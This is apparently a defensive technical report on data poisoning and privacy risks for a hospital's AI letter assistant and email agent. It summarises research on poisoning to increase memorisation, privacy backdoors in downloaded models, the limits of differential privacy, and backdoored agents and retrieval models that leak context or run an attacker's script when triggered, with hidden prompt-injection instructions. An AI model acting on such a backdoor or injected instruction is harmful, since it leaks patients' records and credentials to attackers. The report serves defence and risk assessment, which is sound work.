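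In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on small versions of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text containing a planted six-digit number. The attacker could add data once, before training, and could only query the model afterwards. The attacker also trained comparison models without the secret, to discount numbers to which any model would assign a high probability. Adding 64 poisoned passages cut the median number of guesses needed to find the secret from 9,018 to 230, and raised the share of secrets found within 100 guesses from 10% to 42%.

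That was the strongest version of the attack, in which the attacker knew the text before the secret and could also influence it. An attacker who knew the text but couldn't change it raised the average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, compared with 11.4 bits for the stronger attacker. To gain anything from poisoning, the attacker had to know at least eight tokens of the preceding text, or about six English words. This requirement gives little protection to a hospital whose letters all use the same template.

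Tramèr and colleagues also studied membership inference, or working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This reveals less than extraction, but a person's presence in a cancer clinic's dataset may reveal a diagnosis. They tested an image classifier on the 5% of records that were hardest to identify. With one false alarm allowed per 1,000 non-members, poisoning raised the share of these records correctly identified as members from 0.1%, which is no better than chance, to 43%. People with ordinary records are usually safer from such attacks than people with unusual ones, but poisoning removed much of that protection.

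#### Less knowledge about the target

Later researchers studied how little an attacker needs. In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) extracted personal details such as credit card numbers at rates of at least 10%, and sometimes as high as 50%. They report that the attacker needed only a vague idea of how the user data was structured, and that a few dozen harmless-looking sentences could be enough. Blind guessing is a weak baseline for these rates because it would almost never produce a full card number, whereas an unpoisoned model may also have memorised some of the numbers.

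Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, say that attack enters through pretraining data and increases leakage from later fine-tuning. If so, poison in the web text used to pretrain the hospital's downloaded model could make the model leak more of the letters the hospital later fine-tuned it on.

#### A known format and a matching model

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) targets particular secrets in structured records, such as a named person's social security number. The attack tries to make the true value an isolated point of low loss, surrounded by wrong values with high loss. In the data-only version, the attacker can't change the training process, but must know the record's format and have a stand-in model with the same architecture as the victim's to prepare the poison. The attacker also needs separate poisoned samples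 for each secret, which means thousands of samples for a hundred secrets.

The paper's headline figure for this version is 86% leakage, but that number isn't in its detailed results for language models. Those results show how many of 100 secrets the model would produce with a probability above a given threshold. If the model has a 10% probability of producing a secret on each attempt, an attacker has about a 65% chance of seeing it within ten attempts.

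| Probability of producing the secret | Secrets above it, no poison | Secrets above it, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 0–15% | 92–100% |
| More than 50% | 0–1% | 54–100% |

The ranges cover nine models, from 82 million to 13 billion parameters. In the three Llama models, which include the largest, no secrets exceeded either threshold without poison, and at least 98% exceeded both with it. All the models trained for 20 passes over the data, which gave them many chances to memorise each record. The hospital should expect lower rates if it trains for two or three passes, but the gap between poisoned and unpoisoned models is too wide to dismiss.

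Al Mamun and colleagues also tested federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of records. One malicious participant out of ten made the shared model assign a probability above 50% to between 83% and 100% of the other participants' secrets. This attacker controlled their own copy of the training software, so the result applies to a dishonest partner but not to someone who can only submit text. One of four existing defences compared the direction of each update with the rest, and excluded the malicious participant without rejecting any honest ones. The researchers did not test this defence against an attacker who knew about it.

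#### Knowing only the subject

In Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, an attacker contributed examples to a crowdsourced fine-tuning dataset and then tried to recover the questions that other people had contributed. The attacker knew only what the fine-tuning was for, such as mathematics, and not which model the developer had started from. The finished model returned only text, without probabilities. The attacker's examples taught the model to respond to a topic by writing out a question about it, and the model then reproduced other people's questions in the same way.

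With 50 poisoned records added to 5,040 honest ones, the attacker could recover 8.84% of the questions almost word for word from one Qwen model, up from 2.38%. For a Llama model trained on a different dataset, the share rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. The increase was much smaller for other combinations of model and dataset. For one smaller Qwen model, the share rose only from 1.19% to 1.28%, even with 100 poisoned records. Making the honest dataset larger did not noticeably weaken the effect, which agrees with the earlier finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

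Existing filters missed most of the poisoned records. Two other findings are more useful to a defender:

- Developers can choose whether a model learns to predict the questions as well as the answers. Training it on the answers alone reduced the leakage of questions, although poisoning still increased it in most cases.
- The attacker collected around 40,000 responses, and collecting more recovered more questions. A limit on queries per account would slow this down, and so would an alert for users who repeatedly ask for examples of training questions.

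The questions in these datasets were mathematics and programming problems. Patient letters might leak at quite different rates.

#### Comparing the four attacks

The rates from these papers can't be ranked against each other, because each paper measures something different.

| Source | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls | Result without poison | Result with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
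| Tramèr and colleagues | The text before the secret, and its format | 64 passages, and the text before the secret | Median of 9,018 guesses | Median of 230 guesses |
| Panda and colleagues | Roughly how the user data is structured | A few dozen sentences | Close to 0% by blind guessing | From 10% to 50% of attempts |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | The record's format, and the victim's architecture | Training samples for each secret | 0–1% of secrets above 50% probability | 54–100% of secrets above 50% probability |
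| Furukawa and Oprea | The subject of the dataset | 50 training records | 2.38% of all questions | 8.84% of all questions |

An attacker who knows a lot about one record can make its extraction very likely. An attacker who knows only the dataset's topic recovers a small share of the dataset, but doesn't have to pick a victim in advance. For the hospital, the first attacker might be a former employee who knows the letter template, and the second could be anyone allowed to submit examples.

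### Leakage built into a downloaded model

Data poisoning makes a model more likely to memorise its training data. An attacker who publishes a tampered model can go further and build in a place to store the victim's data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the parameters of two pretrained models, one for images and one for text, so that parts of each model would copy individual examples during the victim's fine-tuning. Each of these "data traps" captures an example and then shuts, so later training doesn't overwrite the copy. An attacker who obtains the fine-tuned parameters can read the captured examples out of them. Feng and Tramèr reconstructed dozens of examples this way.

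The attacker must supply the model or pass off an altered copy as the original. Recovering whole examples from transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots, also requires access to the fine-tuned parameters, which a hospital can keep private. Feng and Tramèr could still tell with 100% accuracy, using queries alone, whether a given record had been in the training data. Their experiments used classifiers, which sort text or images into categories, and assumed that the victim retrained every parameter, so they don't establish how well the attack would work on an assistant that writes letters, or on one fine-tuned with a small adapter.

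A second paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes a related attack that helps reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, and recommends that model developers publish checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from a file. The hospital can use it to detect an altered re-upload of a well-known model, but it gives no protection if the original publisher is the attacker.

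### What differential privacy guarantees

If poisoning works by making one record unusually influential, a developer can limit the influence of every record. Tramèr and colleagues tried a simple version of this on their image classifier by capping the loss from any one example. A moderate cap weakened the poisoning attack but left the ordinary attack effective. A much stricter cap reduced the ordinary attack's success almost to chance and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 87%, but poisoning still tripled the attack's success.

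Differential privacy replaces such trial and error with a mathematical limit. Let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by about 11%, and if ε is 8, it can rise by a factor of nearly 3,000. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, and privacy with δ = 0 is called pure. The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD, which caps each example's contribution to a parameter update and then adds random noise.

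The inequality must hold for *any* two datasets that differ in one record. Suppose *D* contains a patient's real letter, *D*′ contains a dummy letter in its place, and an attacker has added the same poison to both. The datasets still differ in only one record, so the limit is the same as without poison. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point about their own attack. The argument assumes that the attacker wrote the poison without having seen the letter.

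The limit also gives the highest chance of guessing a secret. Suppose the letter contains a random six-digit number, and the attacker gets one guess after studying the model. If the hospital had trained on the dummy letter, the model would contain no information about the number, and the guess would be right one time in a million. Under pure differential privacy, training on the real letter can multiply that chance by at most e^ε. With ε = 8:

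chance of a correct guess ≤ e^8 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 2,981 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3%

If δ is above zero, it is simply added to the result. A δ of 0.00001 would add 0.001 percentage points.

The same ε protects some secrets much better than others. A slightly tighter version of the argument, for *N* equally likely values, limits the chance to e^ε ÷ (e^ε + *N* − 1), which gives:

| Secret | Blind guess | Limit with ε = 1 | Limit with ε = 8 | Limit with ε = 10 |
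|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as a diagnosis | 50% | 73% | 99.97% | 99.995% |
| Four-digit code | 0.01% | 0.03% | 23% | 69% |
| Six-digit number | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

A differential privacy guarantee with ε = 8 can usefully protect a long random number, but it gives almost no protection to the answer to a yes-or-no question. Developers often accept a large ε because they expect real attacks to extract much less than the proven limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that relying on this expectation is unsafe when training starts from an untrusted model. When the starting model had been tampered with, the leakage from DP-SGD came close to that limit.

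Repeating a secret across records also weakens the guarantee. If the six-digit number appears in two letters, replacing it changes two records, and the factor becomes e^16, or about 8.9 million. That is more than the number of possible codes, so the simple limit rules out nothing, and the tighter limit still allows a 90% chance. A hospital whose patients have several letters each should therefore ask for a guarantee that treats all of one patient's letters as a single record.

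### Whether leakage can survive private training

Al Mamun and colleagues claim that their attack gets past differential privacy. They found that DP-SGD stopped a poisoned model from writing out the secret. They then tried to extract it by measuring the model's loss on many candidate numbers and looking for the one whose close neighbours had much higher loss. The table gives their results for one nine-digit secret in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters.

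| ε listed for the run | Loss on new text | Rank of the secret among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | Between 51 and 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | Between 51 and 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | Between 6 and 50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | Between 2 and 5 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | 1 |
| Infinite | 0.71 | 1 |

The secret ranked first only in runs with an infinite ε, which means no guarantee. Those runs clipped the updates and added noise, but too little to make the training differentially private. An ε of 100 or 500 is finite but gives no practical protection, since e^100 has 44 digits. Only the guarantee in the first row is strong enough that anyone might rely on it, and there the attack didn't identify the secret.

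Even the secret's place in the top 100 in that row is weak evidence. It scored below the average for the wrong candidates, so it could reach the top 100 only if the list was short or the scores were very skewed, and the paper doesn't state how many candidates it ranked. The paper also omits δ, the definition of a record, and how often the secret appeared in the training data, so nobody can calculate the exact limit that applied. The attacker in this test could alter the training loss, which someone who only contributes data can't do.

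Differential privacy's guarantee covers anything calculated from the trained model, including the loss for every candidate secret, which anyone who has the parameters can calculate. The researchers are therefore mistaken when they argue that differential privacy limits a record's effect on the parameters but not on the shape of the loss around the secret. If their method had reliably found the secret at a small ε with a valid guarantee, the likely explanation would be a bug in the training software or a secret that appeared in several records.

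In the experiment's runs with very little noise, the model never wrote out the secret, yet the attacker could still identify it. A team that adds some noise and then checks only what the model writes could wrongly conclude that its records are safe. The team should calculate ε and δ for the whole training run, and avoid giving users the model's loss or token probabilities unless they need them.

### Choosing a protection for the hospital

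The hospital can remove private details before training, delete duplicate documents, or use differentially private training. It can also combine them.

| Measure | What it protects | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing secrets | Every detail that the hospital finds and deletes, against any attack on the model | Details that it misses, and unusual combinations of facts | Staff time, and the loss of details the assistant may need |
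| Deduplication | Records that appear in several identical or nearly identical documents | Anything that appears once, and numbers repeated in different letters | Low |
| Private training | Every record, within the limit set by ε and δ | Yes-or-no facts if ε is large, and secrets spread over several records | Slower training and a less capable model |

Removing secrets from the training data should come first. If every letter has a placeholder where the record number used to be, an attacker who poisons that part of the template has no record number to extract there. But the search for secrets can miss some. If the 12,000 letters contain 60,000 names, addresses and numbers, and the hospital's software finds 98% of them, 1,200 remain. A rare disease mentioned alongside a small village can also identify a patient without a name.

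Deduplication takes little effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't protect a detail that appears only once. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, and Carlini and colleagues still recovered hundreds of passages. They recommend careful deduplication to reduce memorisation, but say it won't prevent every attack.

Private training is the only one of the three with a guarantee that covers details nobody noticed, but it can make the model much worse. In Al Mamun and colleagues' unpoisoned runs, the loss on new text was 0.68 (a perplexity of about 2) with almost no noise and 4.77 (a perplexity of about 118) with ε = 10. The second model would be no use for drafting letters. These results come from one small model in a study that was not trying to make private training work well, so a team that tunes its settings for privacy may lose less quality. The hospital can find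 out how much it would lose by training a private version and asking doctors how many of its drafts they accept.

If doctors reject the private version, the hospital can still reduce leakage by training on fewer letters, leaving out the most sensitive clinics, making fewer passes over the data and training only on the answers. None of these steps sets a limit on leakage, so the hospital should measure how much remains. It should also separately control who can see the patient files that the assistant reads while in use, because private training doesn't protect them.

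### A planted-secret test

The hospital can test how much models memorise during its training process by planting codes in letters about invented patients. It should do this on test models that it deletes afterwards, since a working assistant shouldn't be trained on letters about patients who don't exist.

1. Write letters in the hospital's usual template. Give each invented patient a record number with four random digits, so that there are 10,000 possibilities and ranking them all is affordable.
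2. Put 20 of the numbers in one letter each and another 20 in four letters each. Keep a further 20 out of the training data for comparison.
3. Train with the settings planned for the real assistant. Train another model without the planted letters, to check that they haven't changed the quality of its work.
4. Give the model the text that comes before each number and count how often it supplies the right digits.
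5. Rank all 10,000 possibilities for each number and calculate its exposure.

The last step matters because a model can partly memorise a number without ever writing it out. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of planted codes in fine-tuning, uses both tests for this reason. In the fifth step, the hospital should rank each number by how much more likely it is under the fine-tuned model than under the original. Otherwise, digits such as 1234, which are likely under any language model, will rank above the real ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that this kind of correction, using just two comparison models, raised the measured exposure of their secrets from 3.1 to 7.1 bits.

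Planted secrets can be words as well as numbers. *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* (2022) uses sentences with surprising two-word endings. These are closer than numbers to the facts in a medical letter, but their exposure is harder to calculate because there is no obvious list of equally likely alternatives.

The hospital can use the same test to check a supplier's data. Suppose it trains one model on 12,000 letters and another on 9,000 of those letters plus the contractor's 3,000 examples. Both datasets are the same size, and all the planted numbers are in the 9,000 letters that they share. The results might look like this, with median ranks and the exposure they correspond to:

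| Planted numbers | Letters only | Letters and contractor's data |
|---|---|---|
| In no letter | Rank 5,100 (1.0 bit) | Rank 4,800 (1.1 bits) |
| In one letter | Rank 1,900 (2.4 bits) | Rank 60 (7.4 bits) |
| In four letters | Rank 90 (6.8 bits) | Rank 2 (12.3 bits) |

Numbers that did not appear in any letter rank near the middle in both models, as expected. In the letters-only model, a number from a single letter is somewhat exposed, and repeating it in four letters makes it much easier to guess. This is a reason to remove record numbers even if nobody has poisoned the data. Adding the contractor's examples cuts the guesses needed to find a number from one letter by a factor of about 30, even though the amount of data is the same.

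A gap of that size could come from poison or from examples that resemble the letters by chance. The hospital should repeat both runs with different random seeds and, if the gap remains, check the contractor's examples for any that imitate its letter template. A small gap would be less informative, because poison aimed at one named patient might not affect the invented ones. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that tests with ordinary planted secrets can underestimate what a poisoned model leaks.

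## Judging what a poisoned model could leak in use

Differentially private training limits what a model can reveal about the letters it was trained on, but it doesn't protect a letter that a nurse opens with the model this morning. That letter is part of the model's context, and the people who trained the model never saw most of what the context contains. Besides documents and messages, it may include hidden instructions from the application's operator, stored notes about the user, and credentials such as passwords or access keys. A leaked credential can do more harm than a leaked letter, because whoever holds it can open the files directly, without the model.

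An attacker writes the poison before any of this material exists, so the poison can only teach the model a general habit, such as repeating whatever is in its context. Three conditions have to hold before that habit becomes exfiltration:

- Access: the model can read the private data.
- Activation: something in the input sets off the behaviour.
- Delivery: the output reaches the attacker.

For any one request, the risk is a product:

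chance of exfiltration = chance of access × chance of activation, given access × chance of delivery, given both

A poisoned model can leak data only if the attack activates, the model has something private to read, and it has a way to send it out. Most published attack success rates measure activation alone, because the researchers gave the model something to leak and, where it needed one, a way to send it. A rate of 97% is therefore a poor guide to the risk in an application where the model has nothing private to read or nowhere to send it.

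### Repeating the prompt

The simplest habit of this kind is the one that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining, repeating the prompt whenever a trigger appears. After post-training, they gave the models instructions from a public collection, added the trigger, and measured how much of each prompt came back:

leakage = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the prompt

A common subsequence is a series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, possibly with other tokens in between. If a prompt has 40 tokens and the model's answer contains 30 of them in order, the leakage is 30 ÷ 40 = 75%.

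This measure gives every token equal weight, so it doesn't show whether the missing ten tokens were filler or the password. An answer containing only a six-token password from the same prompt would score 15%, even though the attacker would have everything they wanted. Average leakage is therefore a poor measure of how often a model reveals a particular secret, though it is a good measure of how well the model copies its context.

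As a baseline, the researchers tried to get the same text out of clean models with a handwritten extraction prompt, a request worded to make a model reveal its instructions. This is a harder baseline than a clean model answering normally, because it tests whether poisoning gains an attacker anything over just asking. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models given the handwritten prompt, while the poisoned model with 604 million parameters leaked slightly less. The poisoned models' advantage grew when the attacker could try several times and keep the best answer.

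The model copied an ordinary task description from the same message as the trigger, so anyone who typed the trigger already knew that text. A model that copies one part of its context may well copy another, including hidden instructions, but the experiment didn't measure that.

### Copying retrieved documents

Many applications search a collection of documents for each question and put the best matches into the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, tested whether a poisoned model would leak those documents. They fine-tuned three open models on medical questions, with 5% of the data poisoned. Once the system was built, the attacker could only send it questions and read its answers.

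The researchers compared the backdoor with three injected prompts that told a clean model to repeat its context. The table shows how often each method extracted documents from the fine-tuned models on two sets of medical questions.

| Model | Question set | Best injected prompt, clean model | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | MedQA | 50.0% | 98.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | PubMedQA | 44.2% | 30.6% |
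| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | MedQA | 54.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | PubMedQA | 52.6% | 98.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | MedQA | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | PubMedQA | 0.0% | 89.8% |

Gemma hardly ever followed the injected prompts, so a buyer who tested only those would have thought it safe. Fine-tuning for a narrow task can also make a model less likely to follow unrelated commands. On MedQA, the success rate of one injected prompt against Llama fell from 73.2% to 39.6% after clean fine-tuning. A backdoor doesn't depend on the model's tendency to follow such commands, and it did worse than an injected prompt only with Llama on PubMedQA.

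The attacker here is the user and sees every answer, so protection has to come from limiting what the model can access. The model can copy only what the search returned for that question. If the hospital's application checks a user's rights before it retrieves anything, a triggered model can show that user only documents they could have opened anyway. An application is at risk if it retrieves documents first and relies on the model to withhold those the user isn't allowed to see.

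### Agents that can send data themselves

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by running commands, calling other services or sending messages. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on such systems, notes that a backdoor in an agent can affect its planning, tool calls, commands and memory, as well as the text it writes. A chatbot's answer normally goes only to its user, but an agent may be able to send data elsewhere, so the attacker doesn't have to take part in the conversation.

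#### Poisoned demonstrations

Developers often fine-tune agents on demonstrations, which are records of what an agent saw and what it did next. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned these records so that an agent trained on them would send private information to an outside server when it met a trigger. They tested the attack in a simulated shop, where the agent looks up customers and orders, and on a group of simulated websites that the agent navigates.

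| Setting | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Tasks in which the agent leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 4,000 | 40 | 0% |
| Shop | 4,000 | 80 | 1.0% |
| Shop | 4,000 | 100 | 97.1% |
| Websites | About 45,000 | 454 | 99.1% |

On the websites, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225. These counts are of the same order of magnitude as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a much simpler behaviour. In the shop, the attack had almost no effect with 80 poisoned examples and almost complete effect with 100. Removing a fifth of the 100 would therefore have nearly disabled it, but a defender with a real dataset would not know where that threshold was.

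The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data. This kind of leak is hard to notice because it adds one action and then lets the task continue. When the researchers trained an agent to go to the attacker's website instead, it did so in 69% of tasks but completed only 5% of them, which a developer would soon have noticed.

Boisvert and colleagues trained the agent further on the shop tasks, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for finishing a task. The share of tasks it completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the leak rate stayed at 99.6%. An agent that finishes the task earns the full reward even if it leaks the customer's address, so this training does not discourage the leak.

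Clean fine-tuning also failed to remove a backdoor from models that were already compromised. The leak rate stayed above 90% in the simulated tool-use setting and at 100% on the websites. But those models were trained on data that was 50% and 25% poisoned, a far larger share than most attackers could poison. The clean tool-use data also contained at most 5,000 examples, whereas Souly and colleagues needed about 100,000 to weaken a backdoor in Llama.

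An attacker may not need access to the dataset. Some developers let a strong agent explore websites or tools, then train a cheaper one on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in what the strong agent would read. The strong agent sometimes followed them, and the cheaper agent learned from the recordings to do the same.

| Setting | Obeyed the hidden instruction before this training | After |
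|---|---|---|
| Shop | 17% | 100% |
| Websites | 41% | 92% |

The test reused the same hidden instruction as the trigger, so ordinary prompt injection accounts for some of the final rate. The poisoned training contributed the increase, which was 83 percentage points in the shop and about 51 on the websites.

#### Reading stored data and sending it out

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied an attacker who publishes a specialised model for others to download. They backdoored three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters for use by livestreamers, students and people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. The triggers were ordinary terms from each field. An attack counted as a success only if the agent read the stored notes about its user and then made a request to the attacker's server. Attacks succeeded for more than 94% of triggered questions with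 every model and in every field.

On 5,000 general questions, the backdoors activated at most 1.2% of the time. That rate would be misleading for a clinic that had downloaded the carers' version, because its staff would use the trigger terms in their normal work. They would activate the backdoor without knowing it existed, and the attacker would not need to contact them.

The test let the agent read the stored notes and make requests to any outside address, so it had a way to send the data out. Zhang and Pei state that systems with strict network controls, or with only an offline document collection, are less exposed. They also estimate how much would leak over a longer conversation, but they calculated this rather than observing it, and they assumed that the user keeps answering the agent's questions.

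#### Running an attacker's program

The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining can leak data less directly. It makes the model issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. On a real machine, that script could do anything the agent's account allowed, including reading files and sending them out if the network permitted. The attacker could also change the script after the model was in use, so testing the model would not reveal what the script would eventually do.

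The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, kept post-training clean, and compared three model sizes and two kinds of trigger. One trigger was rare text that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, and the other was text that occurs naturally on the target's machines. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts.

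| Parameters | Rare text placed by the attacker | Text already on the target's machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

With both kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded more often in larger models, though three small models are weak evidence about one a hundred times larger. Clean post-training did little to remove the strongest backdoor. In the largest model, it fired on 92.0% of prompts after instruction fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. It had rarely fired right after pretraining, before the model learned the format in which an agent receives requests, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed it.

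Two controls link the behaviour to the poison. Clean models never wrote the command, even when the trigger was present. Poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts at the same tasks without the trigger, and in 0.0% of attempts at a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones at normal work.

Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the command appeared in the agent's output. In the versions with the stronger form of poison, a second model judged that 98.5% of these commands would have worked for the naturally occurring trigger and 93.7% for the rare one. The experiment is good evidence that activation can survive full agent training, but it didn't test access or delivery, and no one's data left a machine.

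### Poisoned retrieval models

An application that searches documents usually uses a second, smaller model to find them. This retrieval model turns the question and every document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. An attacker can poison the retrieval model without changing the language model or the documents.

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) gave backdoored retrieval models to an agent that searches several times before answering. When the trigger was present, the retrieval model could hide useful evidence, keep returning one chosen document, or return material that kept the agent searching and ran up costs. They measured the effect of hiding evidence with F1, a score for how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. On questions that require several documents, the agent scored 55.5 with one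 of the original retrieval models. With three backdoored versions of that model, it scored 54.0 to 55.9 without the trigger and 25.0 to 26.2 with it.

None of these effects is a leak, because a retrieval model only passes documents to the application and cannot deliver anything to an attacker on its own. But it can help with the other two conditions by influencing which private documents enter the context and by supplying the text that sets off a leak. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a backdoored retrieval model responded to questions on a chosen topic by returning a document that contained injected instructions. Those instructions could make an otherwise untampered language model act against its user. The attacker would also have to get the document into the collection, which a hospital that controls its own guidelines can make difficult.

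Poisoning a retrieval model this way requires access to its parameters before the victim installs it. *DisarmRAG* (2025) argues that this is realistic because many organisations download these models from public sites, where an attacker can publish and promote a poisoned one. File formats that prevent a downloaded model from carrying a hidden program don't protect against this, because the harmful behaviour is in the parameters. For the hospital, the more likely harm is an answer that leaves out a drug warning because the search didn't return it.

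### What was real in these experiments

Several of these experiments ran working software, but none of them attacked a live service or exposed a real person's records.

| Source | Tools | Data at stake | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Public task instructions | The model repeated its prompt |
| Peng and colleagues | Working document search | Public medical texts and Wikipedia | The answer reproduced retrieved documents |
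| Boisvert and colleagues | Tools and websites inside two benchmarks | Invented customers and tasks | The agent called a tool with the attacker's address |
| Zhang and Pei | Tool calls run in a sealed test environment | Invented user profiles | The agent read the profile, then made an outside request |
| Hu and colleagues | Command-line agent | None | The command appeared in the agent's output |
| Xu and colleagues | Working search agent | Public question sets | Wrong answers, repeated documents or longer searches |

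The simulated data doesn't weaken the evidence on activation much, since there is no obvious reason a model would treat an invented address differently from a real one. It weakens the evidence on delivery more, because a real organisation may block unknown addresses, require approval or never give the agent a tool that can send anything. Boisvert and colleagues gave their web agent the ability to call outside services before testing whether the agent would misuse that ability. They say such tools are common in deployed systems, and that an agent might still e-mail sensitive content through an approved account where outside connections are blocked.

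### Permissions for an e-mail assistant

Suppose the hospital's outpatient office wants an agent to answer questions about appointments. It would have four permissions:

| Permission | Access | Activation | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new messages | The message and its attachments | Anyone can send text that the agent will read | None |
| Read older messages | 60,000 e-mails | Trigger text may already be there | None |
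| Search patient letters | 12,000 letters | Pasted text from outside may contain a trigger | None |
| Send e-mail without approval | None | None | Any address in the world |

The office can do little to prevent activation. An agent that answers the public has to read what the public writes, and if the trigger is made of ordinary words, a patient could type it accidentally.

Sending without approval is the permission that matters most. If the office removes only that permission, the agent can still read everything and draft replies. A triggered agent might write a patient's letter into a draft, but the draft would stay in the office until a clerk approved it. Removing access to either the older messages or the letters would leave the other exposed. Removing access to both would make the agent much less useful, and it could still forward each new message to an attacker.

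Allowing the agent to reply only to the sender is a weaker limit. It would stop the agent from forwarding a genuine patient's message to a stranger, but not from sending information to an attacker who writes to it. The office should also treat web access as a permission to send, since every page request carries information to the server's owner. The same applies to shared calendars and any other tool that outsiders can see. Requiring approval for all of these would also protect an agent with no backdoor, which might still obey instructions hidden in an e-mail.

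Approval prevents a leak only if the clerk notices it. The office could also scan drafts for patients' names and record numbers, but research has shown that a poisoned model can disguise what it leaks, so scanning for known secrets is not enough. If the clerk caught 95% of leaking drafts, an attacker who triggered the backdoor 20 times would still have about a 64% chance of getting at least one past them (1 − 0.95^20). Restricting what the agent can read is therefore still worthwhile. If it could open only the letters of the patient whose appointment it was dealing with, a clerk's mistake would expose only those letters, rather than any of the 12,000.

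## Screening data before training

The outpatient office can reduce the harm a poisoned agent does by restricting its permissions. A team can also screen the training data to try to keep the poison out. Some checks establish where each example came from and whether anyone has changed it. Others examine the text itself and work much better on a hospital's 20,000 examples than on a billion web pages.

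### Records, hashes and signatures

A team should start with a provenance record, which lists who supplied each example, when, and who has changed it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite.

A ledger helps a team remove poisoned data once someone has found an example, but it doesn't detect the poison itself. If a dishonest writer at the hospital's contractor submits 50 poisoned examples, the ledger will list them accurately under that writer's name. When someone finds one of the 50, the team can use the ledger to remove everything else the writer supplied. Keeping the ledger takes some work whenever data arrives, but reconstructing one years later may be impossible.

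A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for every item, users can recompute the hashes after downloading and discard items that don't match. This detects content that an attacker has swapped in after buying a lapsed domain. The check takes little computation, but it also rejects legitimate changes. If a manufacturer corrects a drug leaflet, for example, the hash no longer matches and someone has to read the new version. A match proves only that the item is the one the maintainer hashed, which may already have been poisoned.

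An attacker who can edit the page where the hashes appear can replace the hashes too. A digital signature prevents this, because producing one requires a secret key. The agencies advise suppliers to sign the original data and editors to sign their revisions. This advice covers pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and preference ratings. They also advise developers to check the database's certificate before each training run, and to abort the run and audit the data if the check fails.

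For Wikipedia and similar sites, whose text is supposed to change, the agencies repeat the advice of Carlini and colleagues to randomise or delay snapshots, and tell developers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. A delay makes the data slightly older but gives reviewers time to remove edits they recognise as bad. However, the agencies concede that a subtle edit can look valid to a person and still affect a model. The hospital could likewise hold new staff ratings for two weeks so that a supervisor can withdraw suspicious ones.

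Ordinary web pages have no reviewers and no original version to hash. For these, the agencies suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. This method is weak against a single operator who publishes the same article on many sites, as the Pravda network does. Counting independent owners instead of sites would be safer, but it takes much more work. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data to avoid using it for now.

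### Limits on contributors and copies

Several known attacks on older systems depended on sending large numbers of samples. Vassilev and colleagues, in a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST (2025), describe attackers who sent millions of e-mails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. In another case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify that family.

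Limiting how much each contributor can supply makes such attacks harder. If the hospital accepts no more than ten examples from any user of the public medical forum, an attacker who needs 50 has to run five accounts. This is easy if accounts are free and harder if each requires a verified identity. The hospital also loses good data from its most active honest contributors. A limit of ten would exclude most of the work of ten contractors who have each written 300 examples, so the hospital has to check their work in other ways. On the web, a limit per site doesn't stop someone who leaves one comment on each of 250 sites.

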